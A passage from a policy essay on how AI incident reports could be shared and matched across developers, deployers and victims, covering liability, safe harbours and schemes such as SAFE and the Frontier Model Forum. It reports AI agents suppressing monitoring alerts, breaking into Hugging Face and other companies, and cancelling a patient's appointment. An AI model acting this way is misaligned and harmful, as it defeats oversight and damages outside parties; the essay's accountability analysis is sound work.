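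Parts of the case support McGregor. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. In a separate subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defines the intrusion partly by reference to OpenAI's blog post about it. A cautious company lawyer could conclude that publishing an incident report helps investigators decide what to ask for.

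But California also accuses OpenAI of publishing too little. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. If so, outsiders could not compare more than 50 of them with their own records. Publishing all of them would have weakened the accusation that OpenAI misled the public. But keeping no record of the unpublished ones might have weakened it too, so the suit doesn't refute McGregor's argument.

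Avoiding the word "harm" in records offers limited protection from liability. McGregor notes that many companies collect complaints and bug reports, which can serve some of the same purposes as incident records, even if they aren't labelled that way. Courts and investigators can still ask for these if they are relevant. Under California's unfair competition law, the attorney general doesn't have to prove that a particular customer suffered a loss.

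In its suit against OpenAI, California seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalty would be only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants changes to OpenAI's practices and the surrender of profits, which could cost far more. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations.

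The two sides also seem to differ on how the intrusion was discovered. California writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says that staff found Hugging Face's credentials on 20 July and then contacted Hugging Face. Both accounts could be true, because Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July. When two organisations match their reports, they should record who told whom what, and when, because a court may later need that information.

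Individual employees may also hesitate to write things down. The Next Web reports that Alabama has asked for the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern. The names would help investigators find witnesses. But an engineer who expects to be named may prefer to raise the next concern in conversation, even though the 15 states asked OpenAI not to punish protected whistleblowing.

### Five different legal risks

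Companies often speak of "liability" as one obstacle, but a rule that removes one risk may leave the others untouched.

| Risk | How it could arise in the clinic's case | What would reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | The patient's lawyer obtains the clinic's analysis of the mistake | A legal privilege for the analysis |
| Regulatory penalty | A regulator reads the clinic's report and fines it for poor safeguards | A promise not to use reports for enforcement |
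| Competition law | Rival suppliers use meetings about the fault to discuss prices | An exemption limited to safety information |
| Contract or trade secrecy | The clinic sends out a system prompt that belongs to its supplier | A contract term that permits incident reports |
| Defamation | The clinic wrongly tells other deployers that the developer's update was to blame | Reporting what staff observed and labelling causes as suspected |

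The ten-field record proposed earlier already avoids much of the defamation risk because it states what happened in one incident, such as "Our assistant used this model version and cancelled an appointment", which is true. It doesn't make a general accusation that may turn out to be false, such as "this model version cancels appointments". The competition risk also looks small, because a version number and a time don't reveal a rival's prices or plans. Detailed failure rates for named products would be more sensitive, since a competitor could use them commercially.

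Deployers and suppliers can reduce the contract risk by agreeing in advance which facts either side may report. Regulatory risk is harder to manage while the law is unsettled, because a company that doesn't know which law applies can't tell what protection it needs. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, consumer regulation or new federal laws against companies whose agents break into other systems.

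### How aviation protects people who report

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System takes confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), funds it, but NASA has run it since 1976 because workers were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could punish them.

If the FAA later finds that someone who reported had broken a rule, it will not fine them or suspend their licence, provided the breach was inadvertent and they filed the report within 10 days. It can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or people the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. It also doesn't prevent a passenger from suing the airline.

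NASA's process is especially useful for matching because its analysts combine reports of the same event into one database record, and can phone the people who sent them, before removing identifying details. A pilot's account and a controller's can therefore support each other without the public learning who wrote either.

The details of AI incidents would need to stay on record for longer, because a deployer like the clinic might report weeks after the developer did.

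### Privilege for patient safety

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 generally prevents plaintiffs from obtaining the findings a hospital sends to a specialist patient safety organisation after studying a mistake. The hospital must still hand over the patient's medical record and other original documents, even if it has sent copies to the safety organisation.

If the clinic were in the United States, its calendar log would remain available to the patient. Its internal analysis of why staff trusted the assistant could be privileged if the clinic prepared it for a patient safety organisation. The developer's analysis probably wouldn't be privileged, because the Act protects healthcare providers, not their technology suppliers.

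The privilege also doesn't cover records kept to meet other reporting duties. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital couldn't use the Act to withhold incident records that state law required it to keep. The same conflict could arise if an AI company claimed that a report it owed to a regulator was privileged safety work.

Patient safety organisations can contribute data to a national network in common formats, but only after removing details that identify patients, providers and the people who reported the incidents. Analysts can look for patterns across hospitals, but they would struggle to tell whether two entries describe the same patient's injury. A similar network for AI would let analysts match incidents that share a pattern, but they would miss most cases where separate reports describe the same event.

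### The law behind cybersecurity sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects US companies that share signs of cyber threats with the government or each other. It shields them from liability, including under competition law, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* reports that the Act also exempts shared information from public records requests and lets companies share it without losing legal privilege. The Act also limits how regulators may use the information, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*.

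As of early December 2026, the Act is due to expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. It has already lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The House's version of the annual defence bill includes a 10-year extension, but the Senate's does not (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, wants any long extension to include limits on officials' contacts with social media companies.

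The credentials and hostname that OpenAI and Hugging Face compared in July would probably count as signs of a cyber threat, but the clinic's cancelled appointment probably wouldn't, because nobody threatened the security of a computer system. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from an update.

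The Act protects organisations from liability for sharing information, but not for the conduct that the information reveals. OpenAI could tell Hugging Face about a stolen credential without being liable for the disclosure, but Hugging Face could still sue over the intrusion.

### Did protection increase reporting?

According to TinyFish, the aviation system has received more than a million reports and has never exposed a reporter's identity. That is good evidence that people will use a system they trust, but not that the penalty waiver caused them to report. NASA's independence and the promise of confidentiality came at the same time as the waiver, so the total doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented.

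Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a better measure of coverage from a different set of aviation reports. Researchers estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. But pilots are rarely at fault for these collisions, so the estimate is weak evidence of willingness to report mistakes.

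The two lapses in the cybersecurity law come closer to an experiment, because companies lost protection and then regained it, but the results are mixed. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, although the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding their sharing. Alger (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* that, according to Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs, some organisations paused their sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse.

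Both could be right. Members of an established alliance already have contracts and habits that can keep them sharing through six weeks without a law, while a company considering its first report has neither. Some companies may also have expected Congress to restore the protection retroactively, as one Senate bill proposed. AI developers and deployers look more like newcomers, so legal certainty would probably matter more to them than the lapses suggest. The evidence is still impressions from people in the industry rather than counts of reports before and after the lapses.

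### SAFE without a safe harbour

SAFE, the industry's draft scheme for sharing incidents involving AI agents, has no safe harbour, which is a legal rule that shields those who report incidents from some of the consequences of what they reveal. Its backers expect companies to join anyway because security firms already share threat intelligence. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback".

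Security firms are used to sharing threat intelligence, which is an advantage, but that intelligence usually concerns an outsider's wrongdoing. A bank that shares a malicious web address is describing what criminals did, whereas a SAFE member would have to describe what its own agent did to someone else, which is much closer to admitting fault. The habit of sharing also developed partly under legal protection. John Strand, who owns a security company, told Alger that laws like the 2015 Act helped bring information sharing "out of the darkness".

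TinyFish points out that SAFE's backers cite aviation but leave out the features that make people in aviation willing to report. The draft preserves the legal rights of regulators and affected parties, has no independent body to hold the data, and offers no immunity from enforcement. A plaintiff's lawyer could therefore request the traces that a member preserved for everyone's benefit.

The criticism is fair, though TinyFish makes aviation's protection sound broader than it is. Waiving a penalty protects an individual's licence, but a similar waiver would not protect an AI company from a customer's lawsuit. Nvidia's Justin Boitano also combined two parts of aviation when he compared SAFE to NASA's voluntary reporting system and an agent's harness to a flight recorder. Investigators use flight recorders mainly after accidents, which the protection for voluntary reports does not cover. SAFE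 would collect both kinds of evidence, so it may need different legal rules for a near miss and for an agent that has broken into another company.

### The case for a safe harbour

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports, alongside independent investigations of serious incidents. Bureaucracy Times reports that other experts told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, that uncertainty over liability is a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes long-term liability protection among its 16 policy options.

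Early reporting is especially useful for matching because developers may delete the traces they hold while a cautious company is still consulting its lawyers. If legal protection persuaded the company to send a short notice first, that could preserve evidence that would otherwise be lost to everyone, including the victim.

A safe harbour could also hurt victims. If it covered the trace, the clinic's patient might be unable to prove why the assistant cancelled her appointment. A company could send its most damaging documents to an exchange to put them beyond a court's reach. The public might learn less, because journalists and researchers often rely on court records to discover what companies knew. California's figure of more than 80 incidents became public through legal action.

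Wei and Heim found that incident reporting systems in nine US industries rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because these aims often require opposite designs. A company won't voluntarily report its mistakes to an agency that will fine it for them. Two separate systems would address this, as long as the learning system's protections don't remove evidence from the accountability system.

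No-fault compensation would also ease the conflict. Haykel describes it as a "net" that pays victims quickly without anyone having to prove blame. If a fund paid the patient for her delayed treatment, she would need the developer's internal analysis less. But she would still need evidence that an AI system was involved, and the fund would need to match reports of the same event to avoid paying for it twice.

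A pilot should measure the share of incidents discovered independently by victims or journalists that developers had also reported to the exchange. The number of reports is not enough, because it could rise if incidents became more common. If the exchange already held developers' reports of 10 out of 50 independently discovered incidents before the pilot and 25 out of 50 during it, coverage would have risen from 20% to 50%. Someone would have to match the two sets of reports to calculate this.

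### Protecting the explanation and keeping the facts

US law already protects what people conclude about an accident in several ways, without hiding what happened. Plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's findings on an accident's probable cause as evidence in a damages suit, but they can use its factual reports. Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff also can't use a later repair to prove that a company was negligent or its product defective. If the developer withdrew Monday's update, a plaintiff therefore couldn't use the withdrawal to prove a defect in federal court.

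Different protections leave different information for matching:

| Design | What it protects | Effect on matching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous report | The identity of whoever wrote it | Patterns remain visible, but few events can be joined |
| Confidential report, with identifiers removed later | The same, once analysts have finished | Full matching before removal, mostly patterns afterwards |
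| Privileged analysis | The organisation's explanation | Facts can be joined anywhere, explanations only inside the protected body |
| Findings that courts can't use | The investigator's conclusion about the cause | Anyone can match a published report |
| Waiver of penalties | The reporter, from the regulator only | Full matching if the report keeps its identifiers |
| Protection for sharing | The sender, from claims about the sharing itself | Full matching for whatever the law covers |

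Including a request number in an anonymous report would tell the developer which customer had complained, but without one, several people who reported the same failure could look like several victims. Recognising duplicates also lets analysts combine details from different sources. Air traffic staff, for example, supplied 7% of the FAA's wildlife collision reports and added information to another 7% that had come from other sources, according to Wei and Heim. An exchange could give each anonymous reporter a random case number and a private mailbox, so that analysts could ask for a missing time or version without learning the reporter's name.

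McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could help a company repair its own product, but it may make it harder to match incidents across organisations. In the United States, privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A company usually loses that protection if it sends the communications to outsiders, so a lawyer might stop the developer from telling the clinic about the fault. A rule that sharing doesn't waive privilege, like the one in the 2015 Act, would partly remove that obstacle.

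The most promising design for matching would divide each incident file in two. The short factual record and the original traces would remain available to courts under the ordinary rules. The later analysis would receive limited protection if the organisation had reported promptly, preserved its logs and told the people affected. The patient could still obtain the record of the cancellation, and the exchange could compare its time, model version and request number with other reports. She would lose access to some candid discussion of the cause, but her own expert could study the same trace.

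McGregor argues that the first occurrence of a failure should be treated as a chance to learn rather than punished. A law could follow this principle by protecting a company's analysis of a new fault, but not its analysis of a fault it had already seen and left unrepaired. Someone would then have to establish whether a new incident had the same cause as an earlier one. The company would have a reason to dispute a match, so a body with no stake in the outcome should decide.

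## Who could run a shared exchange?

No organisation yet collects AI incident reports from developers, deployers and victims and looks for matches among them. Two schemes already pass some information between companies, and governments and industry groups have proposed others. The most workable design is probably a small neutral body that compares short records and leaves the full evidence where it is. It would need governments' help to bring in the developers, who hold many of the logs.

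| Scheme | Who takes part | What it receives | Who sees it | Can it match reports? | Must anyone join? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large developers | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | The members | Only among developers | No |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone can submit | Attacks and accidents involving AI | Accepted members, without names | MITRE might, but its members mostly can't | No |
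| SAFE (draft) | Developers, deployers, suppliers, researchers | Security incidents and some near misses | SAFE, and the public in part | Yes, if both sides belong | No, but members accept deadlines |
| White House process (in design) | AI developers | Breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Federal officials | Undecided | No law clearly requires it |
| Singapore's pilot (proposed) | Interested countries | Failures and near misses that AI users encounter | Undecided | Undecided | No |

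### The Frontier Model Forum

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anything they share has to fall into one of three categories:

- flaws in a model, such as a prompt that gets past its safeguards
- threats, such as the methods of someone trying to gain access to a model or manipulate it
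- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks

Members may use the information they receive for only nine purposes, all related to safety and security. These include testing models, detecting attacks, fixing weaknesses in their own systems and preparing for incidents. A developer can therefore describe a weakness without giving its rivals something they may use in their ordinary products.

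The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies and helped produce resources against misuse. Its May 2026 brief gives no examples or figures, so readers can't judge the claim or tell whether two members ever found they had seen the same incident.

The agreement would probably not have covered the fault behind the three deployers' incidents. The faulty update interfered with the model's "intended functionality", which the first category mentions, but the Forum limits sharing to the most serious risks of frontier AI. The clinic, the travel agency and the shop also couldn't have reported the fault under the agreement, because they aren't members of the Forum. The Forum wants to add other frontier developers and explore sharing with governments, but its brief mentions no plan to admit deployers.

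The Forum also warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger legal duties to report, because members would then share less. The concern is sensible, but two members comparing evidence could discover that an agent has broken into an outsider's system. Their sharing agreement could keep the discussion confidential and still require the responsible developer to tell the victim.

### MITRE's AI Incident Sharing

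MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE list, opened its own scheme for sharing AI incidents in October 2024. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. MITRE says it then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted community that receives anonymised incident data. This gives companies a good incentive to report, because they can learn from other companies' reports.

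The scheme covers accidents as well as attacks, so the clinic could use it. Named collaborators on the project behind it include Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and the hospital company HCA Healthcare, which suggests that large deployers are interested. The list also includes Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The clinic's report might therefore reach other hospitals but not the developer that could look up the request number.

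Anonymising the data also limits what members can match. Another clinic could recognise a similar failure but would struggle to tell whether two reports described the same incident. MITRE could compare reports before removing the names, as NASA's analysts do in aviation, and put the two reporters in touch. The launch announcement doesn't mention such a service.

### SAFE

SAFE has a wider planned membership than the Forum and more detailed rules than MITRE's scheme. Several members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Nvidia, Cisco, Red Hat, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, wrote the draft, which the Linux Foundation opened for comment on 4 August 2026. Axios reports that the alliance had more than 120 members and that the draft invites developers, deployers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and critical infrastructure operators to take part. Government agencies could attend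 as "non-controlling observers".

Members would have to report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- accessed or exploited someone else's system without authorisation
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live system after its operator suspected that it had no permission

These rules fit the Hugging Face intrusion well but would not cover the clinic's cancelled appointment, because the assistant had permission to use the calendar and revealed nothing confidential. Members would also report certain near misses. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects these to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

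The draft sets a deadline for each step, including one for telling customers about exposed data that Cybersecurity Dive describes. Applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, and counting from 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials, the deadlines would have been:

| Step | Time allowed | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible | 20 July |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of data | 72 hours | 23 July |
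| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days | 24 July |
| Publish preliminary facts, when appropriate | 30 days | 19 August |
| Report on repairs | 90 days | 18 October |

OpenAI roughly kept to this timetable without belonging to SAFE. It contacted Hugging Face on the first day, announced its involvement on the second and published a technical report in August. Google was slower in another case. Fischer and Presta write that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

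The confidential report after four business days matters most for matching. If another organisation deletes its traces after 30 days, a public report on day 30 may come too late to save them.

SAFE's biggest problem is that major AI developers have stayed out of the Open Secure AI Alliance. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members, and neither appears to have joined since. Google was also missing at the launch in late July, according to *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026). In early September, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

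OpenAI has backed separate efforts. Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* describes a joint appeal for a coordinated response to AI-enabled security threats. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reports that in September the company also introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents. If every developer writes its own framework, someone will have to translate between the frameworks.

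OpenAI belongs to the Forum, and Hugging Face belongs to the alliance. If the July intrusion happened again, each company could promptly inform its own group, but neither group would have both companies' accounts of the incident.

The big developers may be absent because the alliance favours open models. On its website, the alliance calls open models and open harnesses "foundational to secure AI", while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed models. SAFE promises in its draft to treat open and proprietary systems equally and to prevent any vendor or part of the industry from controlling its findings. That promise would be easier to believe if SAFE were legally separate from a coalition that campaigns for open models.

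### The White House process

The US government is designing a reporting process for AI developers. Its task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter on 15 October 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The charter's adoption began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

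The task force has told companies that it will not tolerate "delayed notification", but it has little power to enforce this. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits. Trump has called it "morally binding".

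On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent, reports that the task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that come forward, and that Michael was still working on reporting protocols with AI companies.

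Developers may soon have several US government bodies to report to. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance the day after the task force's first meeting, and Hoefer notes that it creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. In July the government also announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). If a developer reports one incident to both Michael's office and the NSA, the government could count it twice unless both reports carry the same number.

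The task force's leadership may also discourage frank reports. One of its four leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies. Developers would want to know whether the commission could read what they sent to Michael.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and calls for mandatory reporting with the power to investigate serious incidents. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Lawmakers could avoid some of that delay by doing what SAFE's draft already does and defining an observable event, such as an agent entering a system that its operator had no permission to use.

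### Singapore's proposal

On 28 October 2026, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot in which countries would exchange reports of serious AI failures encountered by governments, businesses and other users. His reason for starting with users was that most information about frontier AI safety comes from the developers. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that the pilot would include near misses and events that existing rules don't cover.

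Participants would first agree on categories of incident and on which details to record. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports, and test the process before deciding whether to expand it. This order is sensible because countries that start collecting reports before they agree on the details may not be able to compare their records.

This proposal comes closest to what the clinic needs, but users' reports alone would mostly reveal patterns. If three countries reported assistants that treated questions as orders, they would still need the developer to say whether a single update was responsible. The pilot would work much better if developers agreed to answer such questions, even if they sent no reports of their own.

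Nothing has started yet. Finland and Norway announced that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion, but they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries: aviation, cybersecurity, dams, healthcare, nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, rail and workplace safety. Because they chose industries with robust reporting systems, their study is a good guide to the available designs but weaker evidence of which design makes a system succeed.

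Regulators usually run mandatory systems, while bodies with no power to punish tend to run voluntary ones for learning. Wei and Heim point out that a regulator may prefer not to ask for reports that could make its own work look bad.

Independence doesn't guarantee that organisations will join. NASA's aviation reporting system had received more than two million reports by 2023. NASA also runs a similar system for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. In aviation, the regulator involved the industry early in designing the system, and trade unions help to run some of the regulator's other voluntary programmes.

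AI looks more like rail in this respect. Developers compete fiercely, the industry is barely unionised, and the harms occur in many sectors. An AI exchange would need to give members something useful early on, such as a warning that another deployer had found the same fault.

Legal duties can produce reports that organisations wouldn't file voluntarily. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the US medicines regulator's main database come from device manufacturers that have to file them. They also cite research finding that consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average under state laws that make companies report data breaches to attorneys general.

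The same research shows how an exemption can undermine a duty to report. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report cases where the thieves had also taken the key. An exemption for AI systems under test could have a similar effect, because the Hugging Face intrusion and all four of Anthropic's incidents began in tests.

Most incidents that organisations can learn from are near misses. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents were similar, an exchange that accepted only harmful ones would exclude about four in five reports. The industries that Wei and Heim examined often collect near misses and harmful events in the same system. An AI exchange could do this too and still follow the Frontier Model Forum's advice to keep near-miss reports voluntary, because reports can use the same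 fields whether or not the law requires them.

An exchange also has to receive reports from the organisations that users contact. In a European Commission poll, consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. If AI users behave similarly, clinics and shops that use a model will hear about far more failures than its developer or a regulator.

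### One central database

A central database would hold every organisation's full reports. Its staff could match two accounts that share no identifier and search for patterns no member had thought to ask about. Wei and Heim describe a US directory of dam incidents that combines material from federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. The directory shows that a broad database is possible when government and industry both support it.

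The main objection is that no operator would have everyone's trust, because whoever ran the database would see everyone's failures. The director of national intelligence chairs the US task force, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to send its traces to a system he oversees. European hospitals might not be allowed to send theirs. China already requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to its own government. The likely result is several national databases, and someone would then have to match reports between them.

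### A federation with common identifiers

In a federation, each regulator, company or repository keeps its own reports but records certain facts in the same way as the others. CSET, in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, defines a federated framework as one where a single authority sets minimum requirements that other organisations adapt. The clinic could report through the health system it already uses, and an airline could report through the aviation system. CSET proposes combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public, because each kind misses incidents that the others include.

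CSET cites healthcare as a warning, because the lack of a common framework there left reporting fragmented and inconsistent. An international federation could have the same problem, since no authority can set minimum requirements for every country. The unfinished ISO/IEC standard might eventually supply them, but adoption will be voluntary.

A more serious objection is that common identifiers make matches possible but don't ensure that anyone looks for them. OpenAI had several warnings about the same software repository in June and July and did not connect them in time, even though they were all within one company. In a federation of 200 organisations, checking every pair would take 19,900 comparisons (200 × 199 / 2), and members would have to repeat them as new reports came in. An organisation that asked all the others about one incident would also reveal to all 199 that it had a problem.

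### A neutral body that only matches

A matching body would receive only short records, such as the ten-field record proposed earlier, with sensitive identifiers disguised. It would compare each new record with all the others and tell both organisations when it found a probable match. Each of the 200 members would need only one connection, to the matching body. The body would not store traces, decide who was at fault or replace anyone's database. National systems could join as members, so countries could compare incidents without giving one another access to their files.

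FLARE-AI's routing could send a copy of each AI incident report to the body that matches incidents, so reporters wouldn't need to know who else was affected. Similarly, the US Coast Guard runs a national centre that takes reports of many kinds of incident and passes each to the right agency, for example a train accident to the railway regulator.

The strongest objection is that a match alone settles very little. The clinic and the developer would learn that they each had part of the evidence about the same incident, but either could still refuse to show the other its logs. GovAI points out that even the EU's reporting rules don't require an independent investigation. Members might also lose interest in a body that only told them to contact someone else, as some railway companies lost interest in their reporting system.

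A separate investigator could answer much of this objection. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents but has no power to regulate. It lets outside experts and the companies involved take part, and access to information about the accident gives them a reason to cooperate. CSET recommends a similar agency for AI. The matching body could refer serious matches to that agency and leave the parties to resolve the rest.

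The matching body requires the least trust of the three designs, because a leak or a court order could expose only the short records. It could also start with just twenty organisations, each adding a few records of old incidents that they know another member also had. They could then count how many of these known pairs the body finds. If it found 40 out of 50, they would know that it missed about one in five, at least for incidents like those.

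A matching body can't work without the developers' logs, and the absence of OpenAI and Anthropic from SAFE suggests that inviting developers to join may not be enough. Governments could leave most of the exchange voluntary and require large developers only to preserve the relevant records when the body sends a probable match, and to reply within a few days. They wouldn't have to publish anything or admit fault.

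### Who speaks for everyone else?

Deployers and users have little influence over the existing schemes. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement includes only developers, and most of SAFE's drafters were technology suppliers. Opening membership to deployers can't solve this by itself, because there are too many of them. Matias and Zhang write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. Most of the businesses using these tools will never send anyone to a committee on incident formats.

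The exchange could reserve board seats for groups including developers, deployers, public authorities and people harmed by AI systems, and give no group a majority. Hospital associations and consumer organisations could represent members who have no time to attend. If every company had one vote instead, a coalition of 120 technology firms would outvote everyone else.

People who never join the exchange need some rights too. The clinic's patient should be able to report an incident without paying or becoming a member, ask for the relevant logs to be kept, and learn whether anyone found a match. Otherwise, the exchange would help companies share information about her case without keeping her informed.

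Countries without large developers are in a similar position to the clinic. They have the injured people and the damaged systems, while companies abroad hold the logs. Australia, for example, depended on OpenAI to tell it which agent had breached its Medicare portal. Such countries have little leverage alone, but the governments interested in Singapore's pilot could jointly refuse to buy AI systems from any developer that won't answer the exchange's questions.

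Developers are the obvious source of funding for an exchange, but relying on them could undermine it because they are also the most likely to dislike its findings. In US aviation, the regulator funds the reporting system and NASA runs it. For an AI exchange, a public body could collect a fixed fee from large developers, so that none of them could cut the exchange's budget after an embarrassing match.
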